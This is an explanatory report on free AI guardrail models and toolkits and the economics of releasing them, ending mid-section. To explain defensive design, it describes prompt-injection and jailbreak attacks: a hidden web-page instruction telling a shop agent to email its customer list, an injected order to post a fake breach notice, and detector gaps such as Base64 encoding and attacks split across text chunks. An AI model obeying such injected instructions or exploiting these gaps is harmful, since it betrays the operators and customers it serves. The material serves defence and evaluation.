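# Free guardrail models released by AI developers and their effect on the guardrail market

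## What guardrail models are and who supplies them

A guardrail is separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of a large language model (the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies). It can block a message, change it, or flag it for later review. Many guardrails use a guard model, which is a model trained only to classify text or images as allowed or not allowed. A guard model works alongside the systems that chat with users or complete tasks for them, but does neither itself, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains.

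Several large AI developers give guard models away. Meta released the first version of its Llama Guard classifier in December 2023, and *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) advised developers to check every input and output of a language model. Google, NVIDIA, IBM, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral also release free classifiers or toolkits. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's cloud business and some security companies charge for guardrails that do much the same work.

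### One message, two checks

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service chatbot that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's application first sends the message to an input check, which tests it against the policies the shop has switched on, such as those covering violent or hateful content, attempts to manipulate the model, card numbers and forbidden topics. The complaint violates none of them, so the message goes on to the main language model, which drafts a reply. An output check then examines the draft. If it finds no violation, the customer gets the reply unaltered and sees no sign of the screening.

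Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation for Google's paid guardrail, describes what happens when a customer pastes a full card number into the chat. The input check blocks the message, and the customer might see a line about not sharing financial details. Amazon's service works similarly. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose message is blocked receives a reply that the shop wrote in advance, and the shop pays for the input check but not for the main model. Blocking the output costs more because the shop also pays for the output check and the main model's reply. If the only problem is a piece of sensitive information, such as another customer's address, the service can mask it and let the rest through.

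Blocking is optional. Google's service has a mode that logs each detection and lets the message pass, and Google Cloud advises customers to start there so they can see how much legitimate traffic a filter would stop before they turn on blocking. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filters offer the same choice, called "annotate" and "block". Even in blocking mode, the classifier only returns a verdict. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with a list of codes for the relevant categories, according to Meta's documentation. Someone has to write other software to act on that output.

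Input and output checks have different advantages, according to Meta's notes on Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces. An input check catches unsafe content before the main model responds. An output check gives the main model a chance to handle an unsafe question safely, so the customer loses the reply only if the reply itself is bad. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the share of requests refused by more. Output checks can also delay replies, because the application may have to hold back generated text until the check finishes. Artificial Analysis counts this delay as part of the "tax" that a guardrail puts on every request.

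If the shop's chatbot can look up an order or issue the refund itself, it is an agent and needs more checks, because its risks extend beyond what the customer types and reads. Microsoft lets buyers place checks at four points: the user's input, the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The checks around tools were still in preview when Microsoft documented them.

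### Harmful content and attacks on the model

Guardrails detect both harmful content and attacks on the model, two tasks that are easily confused. Harmful-content filtering checks whether a text is violent, hateful or sexual, or helps someone commit a crime. Attack detection checks whether a text is meant to manipulate the model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines the two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an instruction designed to override the safety features built into a model. A prompt injection exploits the mixing of untrusted text from users and third parties with the model's proper instructions, which can lead the model to follow instructions its operator never gave.

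A text can trigger a detector for harmful content without triggering one for attacks, and vice versa. Someone who asks a chatbot outright how to build a bomb is requesting harmful content but isn't using a trick to get it. Microsoft gives the example of a document containing an order to post on the company blog that its security has been breached. The order contains no violence, hatred or sex, so a filter for those things would not flag it, but it is an attack if an agent with access to the blog reads the document and obeys.

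Suppliers therefore often build separate tools. Llama Guard 4 sorts text and images into harm categories, and Meta's notes on it refer readers to a different model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for detecting prompt attacks. Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt "benign" or "malicious" and, as Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* notes, is not designed to judge a model's replies. A company that installed only Prompt Guard 2 would have no check on what its chatbot tells customers. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists content safety checks for both input and output, but jailbreak protection only for input.

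Some products filter both harmful content and jailbreak attempts. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails*, a catalogue of free and hosted products, includes classifiers that score the two together, and the big cloud services sell both kinds of filter in one package. Buyers still have to check what each filter covers, even among products that their suppliers would describe as protection against jailbreaks. Google Cloud states that Model Armor judges each message without the earlier conversation and does not decode text in Base64, a scheme that turns ordinary words into strings of letters and digits. Microsoft lists encoding tricks among the attacks that Prompt Shields recognises.

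### Counting the errors

A guard model can fail by missing harmful content or by blocking harmless content, and three figures measure how often it makes these errors. For example, the shop's chatbot might receive 100 messages, of which 10 are harmful and 90 harmless. The guard model flags 17 of them, 8 harmful and 9 harmless.

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Some evaluators instead report its complement, specificity, which is the share of harmless items that get through, here 90%. Many also combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, here 0.59.

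A classifier's precision depends on how much of its traffic is harmful. A real shop would probably see far fewer harmful messages than one in ten. If only 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, the same classifier still catches 8 of them, but its 10% false positive rate means it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 7%, and nearly everyone who gets the refusal message is an honest customer. A precision or F1 score from a test set full of harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would do on ordinary traffic.

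Published figures for real products are in the same range as the invented ones. According to figures reproduced by NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on Meta's in-house test of English text. Results can also vary widely between test sets. Mozilla.ai found that Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of 97% on one collection of attacks and an F1 of 0.24 on another. Since F1 always lies between precision and recall, at least one of them was 24% or lower on the second collection.

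Many products let the buyer adjust a threshold to get fewer missed violations at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. Model Armor's strictest setting flags anything with a slight sign of a violation, and Google Cloud recommends against it for general content because it blocks so much harmless material. A children's service might accept the extra blocking, but a shop probably would not.

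### Four forms of supply

The most basic form is a set of downloadable weights, the trained parameters of a guard model, which buyers run on a machine they choose. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian all come this way. Ordinary hardware can be enough. Meta says Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor, and the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 has only 22 million parameters. Buyers can also pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Llama Guard 4 is free to download, and DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens for the hosted version (a token is a piece of text about four characters long).

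Open toolkits supply the software around the classifier. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python package in which developers write configuration files that set which checks run and when. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes the company's own toolkit, which puts many guard models behind one interface so that developers can swap one for another. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, NeMo Guardrails also connects to commercial services such as Prompt Security and Pangea AI Guard, which makes the free toolkit a sales channel for paid detectors. Other companies build on NeMo Guardrails too. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run it inside OpenShift AI, Red Hat's commercial platform.

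Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell metered cloud services, in which the provider runs the classifiers and bills by use. Amazon charges only for the policies a customer has switched on, while Google charges by the number of tokens in prompts and responses. Updates require no work from the customer, but they can change which messages a chatbot refuses. AWS says it changes its underlying models from time to time to deal with new attacks, and it recommends that customers keep testing their own settings.

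A managed security platform supplements the checks with dashboards, logs, alerts, organisation-wide rules and support staff. Microsoft, for example, advertises its Foundry Control Plane as a way to trace what every agent in a company does, set thresholds and trigger alerts, with guardrails as one of several components. Metered services and platforms can overlap. Google sells Model Armor both as a standalone service and as part of Security Command Center, where security staff can see its findings on a dashboard. Specialist security companies also sell guardrails. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to language models, lists Lakera, Lasso Security and Javelin among the products that work with it.

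The forms differ most in who carries the running costs.

| Form | Computing | Tuning to the buyer's needs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Buyer, on its own or rented machines | Buyer | Developer trains new versions if it chooses to; buyer installs and tests them |
| Open toolkit | Buyer, plus the fees of any paid service it connects | Buyer writes the configuration | Maintainers publish them; buyer installs them |
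| Metered cloud service | Provider, who recovers the cost through usage fees | Buyer sets topics and thresholds | Provider |
| Managed security platform | Usually the provider, within the contract price | Buyer sets policy, often with the vendor's help | Provider |

Tuning is the expense that companies using free guardrail models can most easily overlook. Meta recommends training Prompt Guard 2 further on data from the company's own application for the best results. This requires examples of attacks and normal traffic, and someone who knows how to train the model on them. Small companies usually lack all three, but a guardrail vendor may have them.

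### What "free" means

"Free" here means that the developer charges no licence fee. Running a guardrail can still cost money, and open weights, which anyone can download and run under a stated licence, can come with many conditions on their use.

Meta releases Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 under its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which grants a royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who distributes the models, or a product containing them, must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any new model they build from them and distribute must begin with "Llama". A user who sues Meta claiming that the models infringe the user's intellectual property loses the licence. Meta offers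 no warranty and accepts no liability if the models fail. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, meaning it handles images as well as text, and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union.

OSAI Index's *Llama 4* notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognise this licence. But for the guardrail market, the permissions matter at least as much as the restrictions. A security company may train Llama Guard further, own its modifications and sell the result in competition with other suppliers, if it follows the naming rules and other terms.

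A free tier of a hosted service differs from a free model. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* advertises a free tier, but the classifiers stay on Google's machines and usage beyond the allowance costs money. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them on computing it pays for, even if the developer stops working on guardrails.

Training a guard model costs money, and a developer that releases one for free gives up the most obvious way to recover that cost. Why do developers give guardrails away? What happens to companies that sell guardrails when customers can download a free substitute? And do free releases raise or lower spending on research into robustness, meaning how well a guardrail holds up against people trying to defeat it?

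## How the free classifiers and toolkits work

Whether a free guard model can replace a paid product depends partly on how much work the buyer has to do after downloading it. The first releases came with a list of harms that the developer had chosen, and a buyer with very different rules usually had to retrain the model. By the autumn of 2026, buyers could download several models that apply rules written in ordinary English.

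Most of these guard models started out as general language models, which write text one token at a time. The developer trains such a model further on labelled examples until it writes only verdicts. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard were all built this way, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026). The size of the starting model, counted in parameters (7B means seven billion), largely determines how much memory and computing power the guard model needs.

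### Classifiers with a fixed taxonomy

Meta built the first Llama Guard in December 2023 by training the 7B version of its Llama 2 model on roughly 10,500 labelled prompts and responses, drawn from a set of about 14,000. The labels followed a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories, which grew from six entries to fourteen in later versions. Google later used about as many training examples for *ShieldGemma* (2024).

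The prompt for Llama Guard 4 has four parts, according to Meta:

1. A task line that names whose messages to check, the user's or the chatbot's.
2. The list of unsafe categories, each with a code and a name, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of a code interpreter, the tool with which some chatbots run programs).
3. The conversation.
4. Instructions for the answer: judge only the last message, write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and list the codes of any violated categories on the second.

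The classifier should output the single word "safe" when a customer complains about a broken parcel. If a customer asks how to pay with a stolen card, it should output "unsafe" followed by "S2", the code for non-violent crimes such as fraud. When the shop checks a customer's message, it must leave the chatbot's reply out of the prompt. When it checks the reply, it must include both the message and the reply, because "yes, that would work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

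The category list is text inside the prompt, so a buyer can edit it. Meta's default list includes specialized financial, medical and legal advice (S6), which a bank would probably remove because its chatbot has to talk about money. A buyer can also rewrite the descriptions or add a category, with or without examples. But Meta trained the model on its own categories, and the model may not apply a new one properly. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045 and CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 on a test of how closely models follow a supplied policy, but Zentropi designed the test and also makes CoPE-B-S1.

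Meta has expanded Llama Guard alongside its main models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, list Llama Guard 2 at 8B and Llama Guard 3 at 1B and 8B. An 11B version of Llama Guard 3 added support for images. Llama Guard 4 (12B) can replace the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3, though Meta still sees a use for the 1B model on phones and other small devices. Llama Guard 4 judges an image together with its accompanying text. Meta did not design it to classify images alone and does not support its use on AI-generated images. Meta also optimized the model for English, and developers who want to use it in other languages have to do their own testing.

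With any of these models, a company can filter crimes, hate, self-harm and the other standard categories without a vendor, and can keep customers' messages on its own machines. The category code that the model outputs identifies the rule a message broke but not the words that broke it, so a moderator has to read the message to find out why it was blocked. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on locating the offending passage, and even the best did poorly.

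#### Checks on documents and tool calls

IBM's Granite Guardian, first released on 21 October 2024 according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, checks for harms such as violence, profanity and social bias. Its later versions also check for several kinds of error. Three of these checks concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up documents and answers from them. They test whether the retrieved document is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the document, and whether the answer addresses the question.

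IBM illustrates the second check with a passage about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. The passage gives 16 July 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed the film and 24 December 1922 as his date of birth. The chatbot's answer gave his date of birth as the date of the screening. Granite Guardian flagged the answer and identified the date as the error. A harm classifier would let this answer through, because a mistaken date isn't violent, hateful or illegal. For the shop, the same check could catch a chatbot that promises a 60-day return period when the returns policy allows 30.

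A separate check covers tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video, but the chatbot's command puts the video's number under a different field name from the one the tool expects. Granite Guardian compares the command with the user's request and the tool's description, and flags the mismatch before the command runs.

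IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* explains that Granite Guardian 4.1, an 8B model released in April 2026, replaced version 3.3. Buyers can write their own criteria for it, including formatting rules such as requiring every line to begin with a capital letter. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* gives figures showing that the new version did slightly worse than its predecessor on general safety tests but much better at checking texts against several written constraints at once. So a product that began with built-in categories has moved towards policies that buyers write. IBM advises testing custom criteria before relying on them, and it trained and tested the model only on English.

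Buyers who write their own criteria for Granite Guardian and run it through Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail toolkit also have to phrase each criterion as something bad, such as "the text contains personal data", according to *GraniteGuardian*. The model returns "yes" when a text meets the criterion, and the toolkit treats every "yes" as a violation. A criterion such as "the reply is polite" would therefore block polite replies and let rude ones through.

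#### A third label, and checks during streaming

Fixed categories don't specify how serious a violation must be before the application acts. A frank question about sex may be acceptable in a health service but not in a children's game. The Qwen Team at Alibaba therefore added a third label, "controversial", for texts that are harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. A buyer can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining the model.

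The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the team found examples for the new "controversial" label. They split the training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one classifier flagged more texts than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and texts on which the two disagreed were marked "controversial". The label therefore covers texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe in Qwen's own data, which may not be the texts that a given shop or hospital would argue about. The better mode depended on the test set. The 8B model's F1 was 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on one set of prompts, but 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode on another, evidently because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line in different places.

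Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes (0.6B, 4B and 8B) and covers 119 languages and dialects. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million samples, about 85 times as many as Meta labelled for the first Llama Guard. They could label that many partly because larger Qwen models did much of the work, with a small set of human labels as a reference.

Each size also comes in a streaming version, in which an extra component classifies every token as it arrives, so the application doesn't have to hold a reply back until the output check finishes. In Qwen's workflow, the guard model first checks the user's prompt, and the application decides whether to continue. If it does, the main model passes each new token to the guard model, and the application can cut the reply off mid-sentence. The team reports that this version is only modestly less accurate than the one that waits for the full text.

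### Scores and thresholds

Google's ShieldGemma, released in July 2024 in 2B, 9B and 27B versions, scores how likely a message is to violate a safety rule, so an application can distinguish a near-certain violation from a doubtful one. The prompt contains the user's message and one written principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the message violates it. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". Google trained the model on six harm types: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. The application runs a separate prompt for each type it needs to check. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extended the family to images.

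Mistral's Shieldstral, a 3B model that the French developer released in August 2026, uses the same principle in a simpler form. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw number for every word it could write next, and a higher number makes the word more likely. Shieldstral ignores all of them except the numbers for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns these into a score:

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

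Here exp is the exponential function. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 means the model strongly favors the answer "yes, this violates the rule".

Suppose z_yes = 2 and z_no = 0. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the score is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Only the gap between z_yes and z_no matters, so values of 5 and 3 would give the same score. If they are equal, the score is 0.5.

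The application flags the message if its score exceeds a threshold, which *Shieldstral* (2026) sets at 0.5. The same three messages get different verdicts when the buyer moves it:

| z_yes | z_no | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | Flag | Pass | Pass |

The shop can also use two thresholds, for example blocking messages that score above 0.9 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.9 to an employee. It can do all of this without a vendor, but it needs a hand-labelled sample of real messages to choose the thresholds sensibly. A score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of such messages are violations unless tests on the shop's own traffic show this.

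Google's version of the formula has two extra settings. The first, a temperature T, divides the log-likelihoods of the two answers before the exponential. A value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so with T = 2, the example's score of 0.88 falls to about 0.73. The second, a constant α, is added once to the numerator and twice to the denominator, which also pulls scores towards 0.5. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its own tests, which reduces the formula to Shieldstral's.

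ShieldGemma learned to detect six types of harm, while Mistral trained Shieldstral to answer any yes/no question the user asks. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* describes a prompt with three fields. The first specifies the setting and how strict to be, the second holds the question ("Does this content promote physical violence?"), and the third holds the text or image to check.

Mistral taught the model to attend to the question by pairing the same text with different questions. In one training example, the text is a plan to set fire to a building while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question concerns physical violence and "no" when it concerns a neighbouring category that the plan doesn't fit. A model that only recognised unpleasant text would get the second question wrong. Mistral assembled about 54 million samples. Another language model generated about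 4.4 million of them by rewriting safe texts to violate one category but not its neighbour.

Shieldstral scores a message against one question at a time. A shop with ten rules must either run it ten times on each message or list the rules in the first field and ask one broad question. The second option produces a single score, which doesn't show which rule the message broke. Mistral also warns that the model can be less reliable on encoded text and very long documents.

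### Models that apply a written policy

People train a conventional classifier by labeling thousands of examples according to a policy. The classifier learns whatever patterns distinguish the labels, without receiving the policy itself. If the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a model that receives the user's written policy along with each text it has to judge.

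OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025. An application sends the model a policy and a piece of text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find reviews that look fake. A shop could use it to stop its chatbot from offering unapproved discounts, a rule that no general harm taxonomy contains. If the model gets a case wrong, the shop's staff can read the reasoning, rewrite the ambiguous sentence in the policy and try again the same afternoon. To correct a fixed-taxonomy classifier, they would need new training data or a vendor who had it.

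The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and runs on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Both handle only text. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and OpenAI advises against showing the raw reasoning to ordinary users.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the policy alone. A company with plenty of data and a stable policy may therefore do better with a trained classifier. OpenAI also says the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its own product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing.

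To limit that cost, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in its own products and runs the reasoning model only on the content they flag. Suppose the small classifier catches 95% of violations and the reasoning model confirms 90% of those. The pair catches about 86% (0.95 × 0.90), because the reasoning model never receives the violations the classifier missed. OpenAI therefore tunes the first stage for high recall. A buyer can build the same system from free models, but has to choose the thresholds and maintain both models.

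NVIDIA's current guard model has 4 billion parameters and combines both approaches. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a standard mode, which applies a fixed taxonomy to text and a single image, and a custom mode, which applies the buyer's policy. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks which supplements might reduce cholesterol. The model would classify the question as unsafe under the default policy, but as safe under a policy that permits general health advice. The buyer can also switch the model's written reasoning on or off, an option that appeared earlier in *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. In NVIDIA's tests, the model scored better on some custom policies with reasoning off.

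Developers can also build one free model from another, as NVIDIA did with its Nemotron line. According to Stepanov and Smechov, NVIDIA trained Aegis, an earlier guard model, from Meta's Llama Guard. It built Nemotron 3.5 on Google's Gemma 3.

#### Decision models

Reasoning is slow because a language model must run a full round of computation, called a forward pass, for each token it writes, and each pass must wait for the one before. A verdict that comes after 300 tokens of reasoning takes about 300 passes. Decision models avoid this by processing the policy and the content together and returning scores for a fixed set of answers in one pass, without writing any tokens.

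Two small companies released models of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) explains that live chat has long depended on fixed classifiers because generative models take seconds per check, and that PolicyLM can apply a platform's own policy as fast as a classifier. The announcement was written for Musubi and ROOST, a charity that promotes free online safety tools, so the claims about PolicyLM come from its supplier.

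Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 followed in November. The buyer sends the content with up to 26 questions, one for each policy, and gets a separate score for each. Getting separate scores for 26 policies from Shieldstral would take 26 requests. Zentropi's sample reply shows a score of 0.97, with 118 tokens read and none written.

Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these models don't explain their decisions. A shop that gets a score of 0.97 for a harmless message can't see why, and has to find the fault in its policy by changing the wording and testing again. Buyers can test on their own cases whether a small model applies a long policy with many exceptions as reliably as a large one that reasons through it. Ponak and colleagues likewise invite platforms to run their own policies through several models and see where the results differ.

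The written policy matters more to the guardrail market than the speed does, because it replaces much of the tuning that vendors could charge for with writing clear rules and checking the results. Checking still needs labelled cases, but far fewer than training does.

### Small detectors for prompt attacks

Policy-reading models are poorly suited to the common task of scanning every web page, email and document that an agent opens. There is too much text, and the scan is nearly always checking for the same thing, an attempt to manipulate the model. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, released in April 2025, detects only such attempts.

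Meta's detector comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger is about 140 times smaller than Llama Guard 4. Both belong to the BERT family, an older kind of language model that processes a whole text at once and outputs a label instead of writing. Neither needs a special prompt or a list of categories. In Meta's examples, the detector scores "Hello, world!" at 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions at 1.000. Meta trained the 86M model on attacks in English and other languages. The 22M version is for English text on limited hardware and stops slightly fewer attacks.

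Prompt Guard 2 can examine only 512 tokens at once, roughly 2,000 characters of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. A 5,000-token document makes ten pieces, and the application treats the whole document as suspect if the model labels any piece malicious. This raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and the errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-piece documents. An attack split across two pieces may look harmless in each, which is a reason to let the pieces overlap.

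The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections. Meta dropped it to simplify the model, so the output no longer shows whether a malicious text is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The buyer also cannot write rules for the detector. Changing what it detects requires training it on new examples, so the buyer depends on labelled attack data more than with the newer content filters.

Stepanov and Smechov's Opir family uses the same kind of architecture for broader content filtering. The models take in a text and a list of candidate labels together, and can sort the text into types of toxicity, jailbreak or other harm. In the developers' own tests, the median check of a 1,024-token text took under 30 milliseconds, and under 10 for the smallest model. Because the labels are part of the input, a buyer can try new ones without retraining the model, but a label of a few words leaves less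 room for exceptions than a written policy.

### Toolkits that combine the checks

Toolkits send text to a guard model and act on the result. NVIDIA first released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023, months before Llama Guard. The toolkit divides its checks, called rails, into five types.

- Input rails examine or change the user's message before the main model receives it.
- Dialog rails control how the conversation proceeds.
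- Retrieval rails examine the documents that the application has looked up, and can drop or mask a passage.
- Execution rails examine what goes into a tool and what comes out.
- Output rails examine the draft reply.

Dialog rails have no counterpart in a guard model. The developer writes them in Colang, NVIDIA's small language for describing conversations. For the shop, a developer might define a kind of message called "ask for a refund", with three or four sample phrasings, and then write a flow for it that looks up the order, checks the date, and gives one of two set answers. When a new message arrives, the toolkit finds the most similar samples and has the main language model decide which kind of message it is. The toolkit then follows the flow for that kind, or, if there isn't one, the main model can choose the next step.

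The shop thus gets firm control over a few important conversations without training anything. This slows replies, because classifying the message, choosing the next step and writing the reply can each take a separate call to the main model. Someone also has to write the flows and keep them up to date. The framework supplies mostly structure, so the quality of a content filter inside an input rail depends on the guard model the developer puts there, whether that is Nemotron, Llama Guard or a vendor's paid service.

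Meta's LlamaFirewall, released in April 2025, is a narrower toolkit for agents that comes with its detectors already chosen. It runs three main checks. Prompt Guard 2 scans user messages and outside material for attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to review the agent's reasoning and planned actions for signs of drift from the user's request. CodeShield searches code the agent writes for known insecure patterns. Developers choose which checks apply to each kind of message, and the toolkit can allow an action, block it or refer it to a human.

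Each check can catch attacks that the other misses. Suppose the shop's agent opens a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. Prompt Guard 2 might detect the attack when the agent loads the page. If the wording is too subtle for Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck may still catch the attack when the agent starts composing an email that nobody requested. AlignmentCheck costs much more to run because it needs a large model, and it works only if the application records the agent's steps.

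Other free toolkits overlap with these, including any-guardrail and LLM Guard, a set of input and output scanners from the security company Protect AI. A company can use any of them to build a system of layered checks. The free packages don't include staff to watch the alerts, investigate new attacks and adjust the rules afterwards.

### The main releases compared

In the table, "editable" means the developer trained the model on a fixed set of categories, but a buyer can change them in the prompt. "Yes" means the developer designed the release to accept the buyer's own rules.

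| Release | Maker | Date | Size | Licence | Input | Custom rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | April 2023 | Toolkit | Apache 2.0 | Depends on the detectors | Yes, in Colang and configuration files |
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | 7B | Llama 2 Community License | Text | Editable |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | April 2024 | 8B | Llama 3 Community License | Text | Editable |
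| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | July to September 2024 | 1B, 8B, 11B | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Community Licenses | Text; images with text (11B) | Editable |
| ShieldGemma | Google | July 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma Terms of Use | Text | Editable |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | 2025 | 4B | Gemma Terms of Use | Images | Editable |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B | Llama 4 Community License | Text, images with text | Editable |
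| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | April 2025 | 22M, 86M | Llama 4 Community License | Text, 512 tokens at a time | No |
| LlamaFirewall | Meta | April 2025 | Toolkit | MIT for the code | Text, agent steps, program code | Yes, through configuration |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | Text, including streamed text | Strict or loose mode |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 21B, 117B | Apache 2.0 | Text | Yes |
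| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | April 2026 | 8B | Apache 2.0 | Text, retrieved documents, tool calls | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 4B | OpenMDW 1.1 and Gemma terms | Text, one image | Yes |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral | August 2026 | 3B | Apache 2.0 | Text, images | Yes, one question at a time |
| PolicyLM | Musubi | October 2026 | 1.7B | Open weights | Text | Yes |
| CoPE-B-S1 | Zentropi | November 2026 | – | Open weights | Text | Yes, up to 26 policies at once |

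## Why economic theory expects developers to give guardrails away

Most of these guard models come from companies that also supply something a guardrail makes more useful, such as a language model, chips or cloud hosting. Economists call two products complements if people usually buy them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need hotel rooms. When guardrails get cheaper, a shop that was afraid to let a chatbot talk to customers may start using one, and will then need a language model and somewhere to run it.

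The Miami example comes from Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager. Spolsky wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". A product is commoditized when competing versions become interchangeable and its price falls towards the cost of supplying it. Microsoft, for example, refused to give IBM an exclusive licence for the operating system of IBM's personal computer, which left it free to sell the same system to the hundreds of manufacturers that copied the machine. Competition among those manufacturers made computers cheap, so more people bought them, and each one needed an operating system. Spolsky explained corporate spending on free software in the same way. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and companies that pay less for software have more reason to hire consultants.

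*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that a company gains by releasing its own software free if the release raises its profit on a complementary product by more than it could have made selling the software. A company that is too small to compete in selling the software, or is about to lose that market anyway, meets this condition most easily. Meta has no paid guardrail service, so it gives up little by releasing Llama Guard. Google Cloud charges for Model Armor, so it loses revenue whenever a customer switches to Google's free ShieldGemma.

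### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company would pay $100 a month for a language model with a guardrail, but only $60 without one. An outside vendor sells the guardrail for $25. The company will spend no more than $100 on the pair, so the model's seller can charge at most $75. If the seller releases an equally good guardrail for free, and it costs nothing to run, the seller can charge up to $100 for the model. With 10,000 such buyers, that is up to $250,000 a month in extra revenue. At that rate, a guardrail that cost $1 million to train would pay for itself in four months.

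Buyers still have to pay for the computing to run free weights, which reduces the seller's gain. If running the guardrail costs a buyer $5 a month, the seller can charge only $95 and gains $200,000. The gain also has an upper limit, because buyers can do without a guardrail. If the vendor charged $50, buyers would rather pay $60 for the unguarded model, and a free guardrail would then let the seller raise its price by $40, from $60 to $100. If g is the buyer's monthly cost for the guardrail, the most the seller can charge is the larger of 60 and 100 − g.

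A free guardrail can also bring in new customers. Suppose another 3,000 companies value the guarded model at $80 and have no use for an unguarded one. They won't pay $75 for the model plus $25 for the guardrail. If the guardrail is free, the seller can charge everyone $80 for the model and collect $1.04 million a month from 13,000 customers, slightly more than the $1 million it would get from 10,000 customers at $100. The original buyers also gain, because they pay $80 for the pair instead of $100.

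### Where the seller's gain comes from

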